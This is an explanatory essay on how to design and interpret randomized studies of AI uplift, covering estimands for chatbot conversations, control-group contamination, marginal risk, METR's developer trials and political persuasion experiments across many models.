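Specifying the exact model still leaves open how people will use it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Suri, Holtz and colleagues) measured how much of the gain from a better model comes from users changing their prompts. Its two experiments, in December 2023 and mid-2025, had 3,750 participants and nearly 37,000 prompts in total. Participants were randomly assigned to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts, and did not know which they had. They had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and a bonus tripled the pay of the top fifth.

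In the first experiment, the task was to reproduce a given picture as closely as possible. People with DALL-E 3 got closer by about 0.19 standard deviations. To find out why, the researchers ran the prompts written for the old model through the new one, which let them split the gain:

total gain = (old prompts on new model − old prompts on old model) + (new prompts on new model − old prompts on new model)

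The first bracket, the gain from the model alone, was 51% of the total, and the second, the gain from users' adaptation, was 48%. People with the better model wrote prompts that were 24% longer and contained more description. Those prompts produced no detectable benefit on the old model, so users had adapted to something only the new model could do.

The second experiment asked people to design a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont. The task had no correct answer, and another AI model judged which of two logos fitted the brief better. The new model improved the results by about 0.57 standard deviations. The model alone accounted for 92.7% of the gain. Users again wrote longer prompts, but their adaptation accounted for only 7.2% of the gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

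Hidden rewriting removed 58% of the new model's advantage in the picture-copying task, apparently because GPT-4 added details that weren't in the target, but it made no significant difference in the logo task. Participants in this group and the plain DALL-E 3 group would all have said, correctly, that they were using an image generator, and none could have noticed that the two interventions differed.

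MIT Sloan's article about the first experiment was headlined *Study: Generative AI results depend on user prompts as much as models*. This was true of copying pictures with two particular models. Jahani cautioned in the article that open-ended tasks might differ, and the logo experiment later showed that they did.

Both experiments used old image generators that kept no memory of earlier prompts, so the percentages may not apply to a current chatbot, but the method applies more widely. When a lab upgrades a model, it can rerun old prompts to measure the upgrade's immediate effect. Measuring the effect after people have adapted requires a study that gives them time to practise. A misuse evaluation that relies on old prompts could therefore underestimate a new model, by an amount that depends on the task.

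### The chatbot and the conversation

Chatbots raise a further difficulty because the user helps produce the treatment. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, examine this difficulty through an imagined experiment on whether civil conversation improves people's attitudes to democratic institutions. Researchers randomly assign some people to a polite chatbot and others to a rude one, let them talk about politics, and ask about their attitudes afterwards.

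Two people are assigned the rude chatbot. One is a forty-year-old therapist, who calms it down within a few messages, so her conversation ends up fairly civil. The other is a twenty-two-year-old internet troll, who opens with an insult and ends up in an angry argument. The chatbot's first message was the same for both, but their conversations were very different because of their personalities, which probably also affect what they think of democracy.

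Fresh and Shin distinguish the things a researcher might mean by "the effect of the conversation". Each is a different estimand (the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate).

| Object | What a researcher would learn | Does randomization identify the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | What being assigned to the rude chatbot does | Yes, if researchers randomize the assignment |
| Opening message | What starting with one message rather than another does | Yes, if researchers randomize the message |
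| Policy | What deploying one chatbot rather than another does | Yes, if researchers randomize the policy and it stays stable |
| Later message | What one rude reply in the middle does | Only if researchers randomize that reply |
| Feature | What rudeness itself does | Not without further assumptions |
| Whole conversation | What having this exchange rather than that one does | Not without further assumptions |

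A policy is the rule that turns the conversation so far into the chatbot's next message. It includes the system prompt, the model's settings and any special training. Because most chatbots choose their words partly at random, one policy can produce many different conversations, even with the same person, and its effect is an average over all of them. Fresh and Shin also require that the policy does not change in response to earlier participants. A chatbot that learned from one person which arguments work on election sceptics would give the next sceptic a different treatment.

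The effects of a chatbot's later messages are harder to study. A person's personality affects both their final attitude and what they write, which in turn affects the chatbot's replies. If researchers compare people who received a rude reply in the fifth turn with people who didn't, they are partly comparing people with different personalities, such as trolls and therapists. The original random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it only determined which chatbot each person used.

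The same words can also mean different things depending on the conversation before them. "I understand your concern" may sound sincere after a friendly exchange and sarcastic after a hostile one. Some comparisons have no data, because a polite chatbot almost never turns rude after a long, warm conversation.

The effect of rudeness itself is even harder to isolate, because rude conversations may also be longer, more emotional or more personal. Randomizing the opening message does not remove this problem. An experiment can show that one opening works better than another without showing that politeness is the reason.

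Researchers can get closer to what they want by having software pick a polite or a rude reply at random at a chosen turn. This gives the effect of that reply at that point in those conversations. They can also restrict the chatbot to a fixed menu of replies so that similar situations recur, though the result is less like a real conversation. Or they can use the assignment as an instrument for rudeness. This estimates an effect only for people whose conversations the assignment made ruder, such as the troll, and it may mislead if the assignment also affects attitudes in another way, such as by shortening conversations.

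In studies of AI risk, it is often unclear whether a chatbot's answers caused an outcome or whether the people who received them already differed from those who didn't. If students whose chat logs contain complete solutions do worse in the exam, the solutions may have harmed them, or struggling students may have asked for more solutions. In a misuse trial, participants who got usable instructions may have succeeded because they knew what to ask. Logs can suggest an explanation in both cases, but a researcher who wants to know the effect of complete solutions should randomize whether the chatbot gives them.

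However, many decisions require only the policy effect. A school choosing between two tutors doesn't need to know which sentence helped. The finer estimands matter to someone who wants to redesign the tutor or predict what a different one will do.

### Offering access and using it

People given access to an AI system may ignore it, and people in the control group may use one anyway. The difference between the groups as assigned is therefore the effect of offering access, which trial researchers call the intention-to-treat effect. The effect on people who use the system is a different estimand.

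Comparing users with non-users would discard the benefit of randomization, because students choose whether to use the chatbot. Under some assumptions, the effect of use can instead be calculated from the effect of the offer:

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ (share who use it when offered − share who use it when not offered)

Suppose 60% of students who are offered a chatbot use it, 10% of the control group find one for themselves, and the offer raises the average exam score by 2 points. The effect of use is then 2 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 4 points for compliers, the students who use the chatbot if and only if they get the offer. This calculation assumes that the offer changes scores only through use, and that it discourages nobody from using the chatbot. The first assumption fails if users share what they learn with classmates who never open the chatbot.

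A school deciding whether to buy licences that students may ignore needs to know the effect of offering the chatbot. A student deciding whether to use a chatbot she already has needs to know the effect of using it, provided that she resembles the compliers, who used the chatbot because it was offered to them. A school that wants to make use compulsory needs a trial of compulsory use, because neither estimate shows how using the chatbot would affect students who would never choose to use it.

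A lab deciding whether to release a model should look at both the effect of offering access and the effect of use. The effect of offering access is averaged over everyone who could get it, so it may be small just because most people have no interest in the dangerous task. The effect of use is more informative about a determined attacker, but it is still an average over everything that counts as use, from a single question to a month of work.

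Trials can also find different effects of using an AI tool because they offered it in different ways. *The role of assignment in defining and identifying causal effects* (2024) argues that the effect of a treatment strategy may vary between randomized trials that assign people to it in different ways. If one school emails students a link to a chatbot and another has a teacher demonstrate good questions to ask it, different kinds of students will use the chatbot in each school, and they will have learned to use it differently.

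Researchers should choose among these quantities before they design the study. An international guideline describes how to do this for drug trials, and *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues) explains how the choice of estimand then guides the study's design, data collection and method of analysis.

### What the guidelines for AI trials require

Several of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* concern the intervention. Under these guidelines, researchers should use a pinned model version, track who actually uses the AI through activity logs or screen recordings, and decide in advance what counts as compliance, such as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. The main analysis should estimate the effect of offering the AI, with the effect on compliers as a check.

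The guidelines also ask researchers to measure people's skill with AI before assigning them to groups, and to balance the groups on that skill. Researchers should share their prompts along with their other materials and, if the system changed during the study, test whether the results still hold. Both groups should have the same interface apart from the AI, so the group without it should see a placeholder where the chatbot would be. Researchers should not bundle the AI with a better design or extra training.

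The advice against bundling suits a study of what AI adds by itself better than it suits a purchasing decision. If a supplier sells an AI tutor only with a day of teacher training, a trial without the training would test something the school can't buy. In that case it is better to keep the bundle and describe it fully, or to add a third group that gets the training alone. The guidelines are also new, and according to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

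### A specification for an invented study

Suppose researchers want to know how offering an AI tutor for one term affects the algebra scores of fourteen-year-olds, in an exam without AI. The comparison group does the same exercises without the tutor, and its condition needs an equally full description. For the tutor group, the specification could look like this:

| Part | What students get | What researchers record |
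|---|---|---|
| Model | One dated snapshot, which the supplier has agreed to keep for twelve weeks | The version label on every reply, and answers to 50 fixed questions each Monday |
| System prompt | Instructions to give one hint at a time, and a full solution only after three attempts | The complete text, and how often the tutor gives a solution too early |
| Tools | A calculator, without web search or memory of earlier chats | Every use of the calculator |
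| Safeguards | The supplier's standard filter for under-18s | Each refusal and the request that led to it |
| Interface | A page on school laptops with the exercise on the left and the chat on the right | Screenshots and any outages |
| User training | One 40-minute lesson on asking for hints | Attendance, and a test of AI skills before random assignment |
| Time | Two 30-minute sessions a week for ten weeks, with no access at home | Active minutes and number of messages |
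| Permission and encouragement | A weekly reminder from the teacher that students may use the tutor, with no reward for doing so | The teacher's script and the number of reminders |

The researchers also write down these rules in advance. If the supplier withdraws the snapshot in week six, they will move every student to the new one on the same day, report the date, and describe the result as the effect of offering a tutor that changed partway through the term. They will count a student as a user if she sends at least five messages in at least half of the sessions.

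The lesson on asking for hints is the most debatable item. If only the tutor group gets it, the trial estimates the effect of the tutor and the lesson together. That is the right effect to estimate for schools that will teach the lesson, but it may overstate the benefit for schools that will just hand out passwords. If the researchers expect most schools to skip the lesson, they should drop it from the trial, even though the tutor may then look less effective.

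## Choosing the comparison and the outcome

Even a fully specified AI system has no uplift until somebody names the comparison condition.

### One model and three amounts of uplift

In a hypothetical trial, 30% of novices given a new model complete a difficult technical task. Researchers randomly assign other novices to work with no tools, with the internet but no AI, or with an older model that anyone can download for free.

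| Comparison | Success rate | Difference | Ratio | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5% | 25 points | 6.0 | How much does the new model add to what novices already know? |
| The internet | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 | How much does it add to what they could find by searching? |
| Older free model | 28% | 2 points | 1.07 | How much does it add to the AI they can already get? |

Depending on the comparison, it can be true that the new model makes novices six times as likely to succeed or that it makes almost no difference. The most useful comparison is usually with what people would have if the decision went the other way. A company deciding whether to release the new model should compare it with the older one, because people will have the older one either way. A government that wants to know what chatbots as a whole have added should compare against the internet group. The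 group with no tools matches few real decisions, since nearly everyone who has a chatbot also has a search engine.

The right comparison can also change over time. If a rival will release an equally good free model in three months, holding the new model back delays its effects by only three months.

The difference between success rates is more useful than their ratio for predicting how many more people will succeed. If 1,000 novices try the task, 250 more will succeed with the new model than with no tools, and 20 more than with the older model. A rise from 0.1% to 0.6% is also sixfold, but it adds only five successes per thousand. Reporting both success rates lets readers calculate the difference and the ratio.

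Small differences also require much larger trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 35 people per group when comparing the new model with no tools, 290 when comparing it with the internet, and 8,000 when comparing it with the older model. A trial with 110 participants, the median in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, would probably find "no significant uplift" over the older model whether or not the new one helped more.

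Many companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, many of these thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities without specifying whether the humans in the comparison already have AI. The hypothetical model could pass or fail a threshold of "10 points of uplift" depending on which comparison the company uses.

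Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition, the comparison group within a study, from the baseline, a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. In the example, researchers could use the internet group as the control and the older model's 8-point gain over the internet as the baseline for the new model's 10-point gain. If the two gains came from separate trials, differences between the participants could explain the 2-point gap.

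A control group's success rate can be valuable in itself. An essay by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discusses a biology trial whose results helped establish how much novices could do, which had been a major point of disagreement. Knowing this makes a larger effect in a future trial easier to interpret.

### Marginal risk and the boiling frog

In debates about open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the comparison with existing technology is called marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a framework for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Marginal risk is the risk that an open model adds beyond closed models and older tools such as web search:

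marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The framework has six steps. An analyst identifies a threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Before blaming a model for losses from scam emails, for example, the analyst would find out how many convincing scam emails people already send and how many of them spam filters stop. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research on several kinds of misuse and found that the research was not enough to show how much risk open models added.

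Policymakers and companies soon used similar reasoning. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration weighed the marginal risks and benefits of open models and recommended monitoring rather than restricting them. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss open models in August 2025, it compared them with other companies' open models. It concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier.

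One objection to this approach is that small increases can add up to a large one. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. For example, a regulator might block any model that raises novices' success rate by more than 5 points over the best free model. Starting from the 20% who succeed with the internet, five successive models could each add 2 points and bring the rate to 30% without breaking the rule, and twenty more could bring it to 70%.

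The objection is strong against using marginal risk for every decision, but weaker against using it for a single release. If a free model already lets 28% of novices complete the task, a company that withholds a slightly better one prevents very little. A regulator writing a rule for all five companies should instead compare a world with all five models to a world with none, which gives a difference of 10 points. A health agency planning its vaccine stockpile needs the 30% itself, because it has to prepare for everyone who can do the task, whichever model they use.

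Researchers can avoid hiding the total by reporting the success rate, the gain over the latest alternative and the gain since a fixed earlier date. Comparisons with the fixed date get harder as time passes. Paskov and colleagues warn that an outdated baseline may no longer reflect realistic conditions. People who have used chatbots for years may also work differently from those who tried the same task before chatbots existed.

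### When the comparison group uses AI too

Contamination occurs when people in the control group use AI that the study forbids. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is a much bigger concern in these studies than in drug trials, where the control group probably can't get the drug. A participant allowed only the internet can open a chatbot in another tab.

If 40% of the internet group in the hypothetical trial secretly used the new model, and it helped them as much as everyone else, then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 20% = 24% of the group would succeed. The measured uplift would fall from 10 points to 6. The formula for the effect of use from the previous section corrects this, since 6 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 10, but researchers need to know what share of the group cheated to use it.

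The correction becomes less useful as AI use spreads. If 90% of the control group used AI, the measured difference would be only one point, which chance could easily hide. The corrected estimate would also describe only the compliers, who would make up 10% of participants and are probably a poor guide to determined attackers or enthusiastic students.

Participants can also benefit from AI without breaking any rules. A search engine may put an AI-written answer above its results, or a classmate in the AI group may pass on a good idea. Paskov and colleagues call this second kind of indirect exposure a spillover.

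The practitioners suggested remedies such as lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, monitoring AI use, and scheduling the groups at different times. They also suggested an "amnesty" after the study, so that people can admit to cheating without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. Excluding these data can bias the result, however, because cheaters may differ from everyone else. Rewards for good performance encourage the effort that a real attacker would make, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

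A control group can use AI when the question is whether a chatbot improves on what people already do. Bean and colleagues let their control group use whatever they normally would at home, which suits this question. Researchers asking it should record which tools the control group used, because the answer will change as people's habits change.

### METR's trials with software developers

As AI spreads, it also becomes harder to find people willing to join a group without it. METR ran into this problem when it tried to repeat its best-known experiment. In the original, run in early 2025, researchers had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up by about 20%. Demirer and colleagues cite this slowdown.

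METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported these results:

| Experiment | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
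| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up was probably larger, because the experiment missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

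Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of seven tasks and eight hours on each of the other three, for a total saving of 31%. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because she chose the tasks before the researchers assigned them.

The second experiment had other problems too. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Becker and colleagues therefore consider the data only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown since early 2025.

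The researchers considered several new designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to one condition for all tasks would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but might discourage more developers from joining. The researchers could also choose the tasks themselves.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that took the last approach and gave everyone AI. Participants got a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further, and had eight hours to make it run as fast as possible. The researchers randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

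Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so it avoided the main reason people refuse to take part. But its speed-up of 1.8 is for a newer model over an older one, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier estimates, which compared AI with no AI. It also comes from a single task. If later pilots compare each new model with the previous one, researchers could multiply the speed-ups to estimate the total gain. This would work only if the tasks and the participants' skills stayed similar, and the total would still leave out the first model's gain over no AI.

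### From test questions to harm

Researchers often measure an outcome that is easier to observe than the one people care about. In claims about AI risk, people commonly switch between four outcomes.

| Outcome | Example | Assumptions needed to reach the next outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Answering test questions | Choosing the right laboratory method in a quiz | The quiz covers what the task requires, and people can carry out what they know |
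| Finishing a task with AI | Completing the procedure with a chatbot open | People learn from the work and remember it |
| Unaided skill | Repeating the procedure later without AI | Some people want to cause harm, try to, and get past the remaining obstacles |
| Harm in the world | An actual attack | |

A model's results on test questions may not predict how much it helps people with tasks, because a task requires more than knowledge. For instance, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found a gap between models' results on computer-based tests and their usefulness in a laboratory. A task can also differ too much from real life. One practitioner running a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that, if the tasks aren't realistic, "who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another said that a study has to pick one route to an attack, and that finding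 no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

Finishing a task with AI doesn't show that a person has learned to do it. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that higher scores with AI may not mean that human capability has improved. The word "skill" can obscure this difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* defines "real uplift" as raising a novice's real-world skills to the point of competently performing a complex technical task. But if novices have AI while they work, researchers are measuring what novices can do with help. Unaided skill is usually the outcome that matters for a claim about learning, but an attacker who can keep using the chatbot may not need it.

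The step to harm involves the most assumptions. A simple model is:

successful attacks = people who try × share who complete the task × share who then get past everything else

If 100 people attempt an attack, 20% complete the task and 5% of those overcome the remaining obstacles, the expected number of successful attacks is one. If AI raises the completion rate to 30%, the expected number rises to 1.5. If better defences also cut the share who overcome the remaining obstacles from 5% to 2%, it falls to 0.6, even though AI still helps each attacker. AI might also persuade more people to try. A trial of task completion estimates only the completion rate, not how many people try or what share of those who complete the task overcome the remaining obstacles.

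### How a claim slides between outcomes

Even "time saved" can refer to several quantities, because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours making four code changes. AI halves the time each code change takes, and she uses the time she saves to make four more.

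Her old work, four documents and four code changes, took eight hours without AI and would take six with it. The ratio is 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33, so her uplift on old tasks is 33%. Her new work, four documents and eight code changes, takes eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, an uplift of 50%. If she measures value as the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes, the value of her work rises by 41%. The three figures diverge as AI gets better at particular tasks. If AI instead makes code changes five times faster, they are 67% for old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for new tasks.

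People who estimate how long their current work would have taken without AI may overstate what they have gained, because some of that work is only worth doing because AI makes it quick. The research group Epoch AI asked AI judges to estimate how long engineers' work would have taken without AI, and for this reason it treats the results as an upper bound on time saved. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work, depending on the question. Both figures rest on respondents' own impressions, which METR's 2025 trial had shown can be badly wrong.

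The same slide can occur with much larger numbers. The AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It would be easy to conclude that AI had made Anthropic's research eight times faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, estimated how much of the increase would remain at later steps. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and used a standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work:

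gain in a researcher's output = (gain in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This assumes that AI helps only with coding and that each new line of code is worth as much as an old one. If AI-written code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold gain becomes 4.4-fold. A more detailed version of the model then gives a 1.8- to 2.1-fold gain in researchers' output, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5-fold. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, so a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output might speed up overall progress by only about 1.8 times.

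Kwa's figures depend heavily on a guess about how researchers spent their time, and others at METR disagree with the analysis. Still, an eightfold gain in code is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the pace of the company's overall progress.

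## Sampling systems, tasks and real uses

A trial with 10,000 participants can measure the effect of one chatbot very precisely. But a claim about chatbots in general also depends on how many chatbots were sampled, and this trial sampled only one. Recruiting more participants would not change that. Similarly, a trial that uses one essay question gives little evidence about essays in general, however many students answer it.

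### Words, videos and chatbots

Psychologists have argued about this problem for more than fifty years. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticized the statistics psychologists used to study language. For example, researchers might show 50 people the same 20 nouns and 20 verbs to find out whether people recognize nouns faster than verbs. The usual statistical test treated the people as a sample from a larger population but the 40 words as the whole language. A significant result meant that new participants would probably respond to those 40 words in the same way, but it did not show that people recognize nouns faster in general, because a few very familiar nouns could have produced the whole difference.

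Statisticians call the words in a study a fixed effect if the conclusion covers only those words, and a random effect if they stand for a larger population. Clark argued that researchers who draw conclusions about a language have to treat the words as a random effect, just as they do with the people in the study.

Tal Yarkoni extended the argument to much of psychology in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022). One of his examples is a study of eyewitness memory in which people who described a robber in words became worse at recognizing him. Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment with a large sample of people but only the same video of a robbery, so they learned little about whether describing faces harms memory in general.

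In a study of AI, the system can play the same role as the video. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) take the strict view that findings reliably apply only to the specific instances of the models tested. As evidence, they cite a prime-number benchmark on which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Their warning is fair for a study of one model, but a study of many models can support a broader claim, with an estimate of its uncertainty.

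Whether the system counts as a sample depends on what the study is about. Argyle and colleagues distinguish studies of LLMs from studies that use an LLM to deliver a treatment. Researchers who use a chatbot to study how people react to polite disagreement mainly need to check that the chatbot disagreed politely, while researchers who want to know how persuasive LLMs are need a sample of LLMs.

### How many systems a general claim needs

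Researchers test M systems on T tasks with N people, whom they spread evenly over all the combinations. If the systems and tasks are random samples from the classes in the claim, then approximately:

variance of the average effect = (A ÷ M) + (B ÷ T) + (C ÷ (M × T)) + (D ÷ N)

A is the variance of the true effect between systems, and B is its variance between tasks. C covers particular pairings of system and task, such as a chatbot that is good in general but bad at geometry. D covers measurement error and differences between people. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, is the square root of the total.

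Suppose effects differ between systems by a standard deviation of 0.2, so A is 0.04. To keep the example simple, effects don't differ between tasks. D is about 4 if the researchers compare two equal groups and measure the outcome in standard deviations. The standard error for the whole class of systems is then:

| Participants | One system | 19 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
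| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With one system, the standard error can't fall below 0.2, however many people take part. With 19 systems, it can fall to √(0.04 ÷ 19), or about 0.05. A hundred people spread over 19 systems provide about as much information about the class as 10,000 people who all use the same system.

Standard software would report a standard error of 0.02 for the trial with one system and 10,000 people. That is correct for the system in the trial but ten times too small for the class of systems. The researchers could not detect this from their data, because a trial of one system contains no information about how much systems differ.

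The formula assumes that the systems are independent draws, which is rarely true. Researchers choose models that are popular, cheap or easy to get, and models from one company share data and training methods. Suppose a study has 20 models, five from each of four companies, and the variance across models is 0.04, half of it between companies. The variance of the average is then 0.02 ÷ 4 + 0.02 ÷ 20 = 0.006, which gives a standard error of 0.08, about the same as a study of seven unrelated models would have.

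Differences between systems add no uncertainty to a claim if every system it covers has been tested, as when a school tests all five AI tutors on its short list. No one can sample next year's models, so a claim that includes them needs a separate argument that they will resemble the present ones.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, provide real numbers for the formula. They had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten US political issues, and then asked 25,982 people for their opinions. A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 percentage points towards its position. The effect also differed between models, issues and individual messages:

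| Source of variation | Standard deviation (points) | Number in the study | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, after allowing for size | 0.98 | 24 | 0.04 |
| Issues | 2.32 | 10 | 0.54 |
| Messages | 3.42 | 720 | 0.02 |

These contributions to the variance add up to 0.59, which gives a standard error of 0.77 points before we count the participants. The published confidence interval, 4.07 to 7.48, implies a total standard error of about 0.87. About nine-tenths of the 0.59 comes from having only ten issues. Spreading the same 720 messages over 100 issues would have cut the 0.77 to about 0.33, whereas doubling the number of participants would not have reduced it. A study of one message from one model on one issue would have had a standard error of at least 4.2 points, which is most of the average effect.

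### A persuasion study with 19 models and 707 issues

The same group then ran one of the broadest studies of AI and people so far. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with an LLM instructed to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

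The researchers randomly varied the model, the instructions it received, and whether it had information about the person. Across the experiments they used 19 LLMs and 707 issues. Ten issues came from YouGov opinion polls. For the other 697, the researchers collected topics from YouGov's website and had GPT-4o generate more under 15 headings, such as healthcare and immigration, with equal numbers of liberal and conservative positions. They then removed unclear or irrelevant ones by hand. With this many issues, it is very unlikely that one odd issue produced the result, although they are not a random sample of everything people argue about.

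| Change | Effect on persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open models | +2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, companies' models | +0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | +2.3 |
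| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 |

The most important number here for anyone planning a study is the 3.5-point gap between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The two were thought to be the same size but differed in post-training, which turns a model trained on huge amounts of text into a usable product. A study that tested "GPT-4o" on only one date would have missed this gap, which is larger than the 3.2-point gain estimated for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

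The researchers trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Fine-tuning models on 9,000 earlier conversations that had worked well made no significant difference.

The effect of size depended on which models the researchers compared. Among open models that the researchers post-trained in the same way, ten times the computing power added 1.8 points. Among models that companies post-trained with their own methods, it added 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The claim "Larger LLMs are more persuasive" is therefore well supported when post-training is the same, but size is a poor guide to which commercial model is more persuasive.

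The sample of 19 models is less diverse than it sounds, because nine of the 13 models in the first experiment were versions of one Chinese model, Qwen1.5. The participants were also paid to take part, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot.

The finding about facts and evidence did not hold for all later models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven mostly newer models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. Instructions to use information had no overall advantage. In November, these instructions raised the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Because the effect of the instructions varied with the model, an average over one set of models was a poor forecast for another.

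Chen and colleagues used only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, so their results are stronger evidence about differences between models than about politics in general. The standard error for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.4 points on the minimum wage alone. It rose to 5.1 points when they treated their four combinations of issue and position as a sample from a larger set, even though that estimate used more data.

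### Finding out what people use AI for

A claim about real use needs a sample of real uses, and benchmarks are a poor source of these. Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* that a model's high score in mathematics does not mean that people use it for mathematics. If real uses differ greatly from the benchmark, the score is also weak evidence of how well the model will do in those uses or what harm might follow.

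Balayn and colleagues examined 111 public documents from the main AI developers, including marketing pages and technical reports. The documents described potential uses more often than actual ones and rarely reported where or when people used AI. Many gave too little detail about their methods and made claims too general for their data.

Surveys can cover every product and include people who don't use AI, but they depend on respondents' memory and honesty. Usage logs record what people typed, but only into one company's products. They rarely show why someone asked or what happened next, such as whether a student passed the exam.

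Companies can study logs without having staff read private conversations. In Anthropic's system, Clio, a model summarizes each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model names the groups. The system drops any group with too few users before analysts see the results. OpenAI has used a simpler method, in which a model sorts messages into fixed categories and researchers see the totals. Both methods depend on the model classifying conversations correctly.

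*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, found that about 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. About 10% of messages were requests for tutoring or teaching, and about 4% concerned programming.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations in Claude's consumer product and 44% of API traffic. These figures are not strictly comparable with OpenAI's, because the categories differ and OpenAI's study counted messages rather than conversations. Still, the gap is so large that neither company's logs could represent how people use LLMs in general. Both sets of figures are also more than a year old, so researchers planning a study should look for newer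 ones.

The ChatGPT study covered consumer accounts and excluded business and education accounts, users under 18, people who had opted out of training on their messages, and banned accounts. It is therefore weak evidence about schoolchildren and about misuse. Anthropic's figures leave out use of other companies' models. Neither source covers models that people download and run on their own computers, because companies have no logs of that use.

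### Reweighting results to real uses

An average effect depends on the mix of uses, as in the earlier example of two schools. If a study measures the effect of each use separately, researchers can recalculate the average for the mix found in real life.

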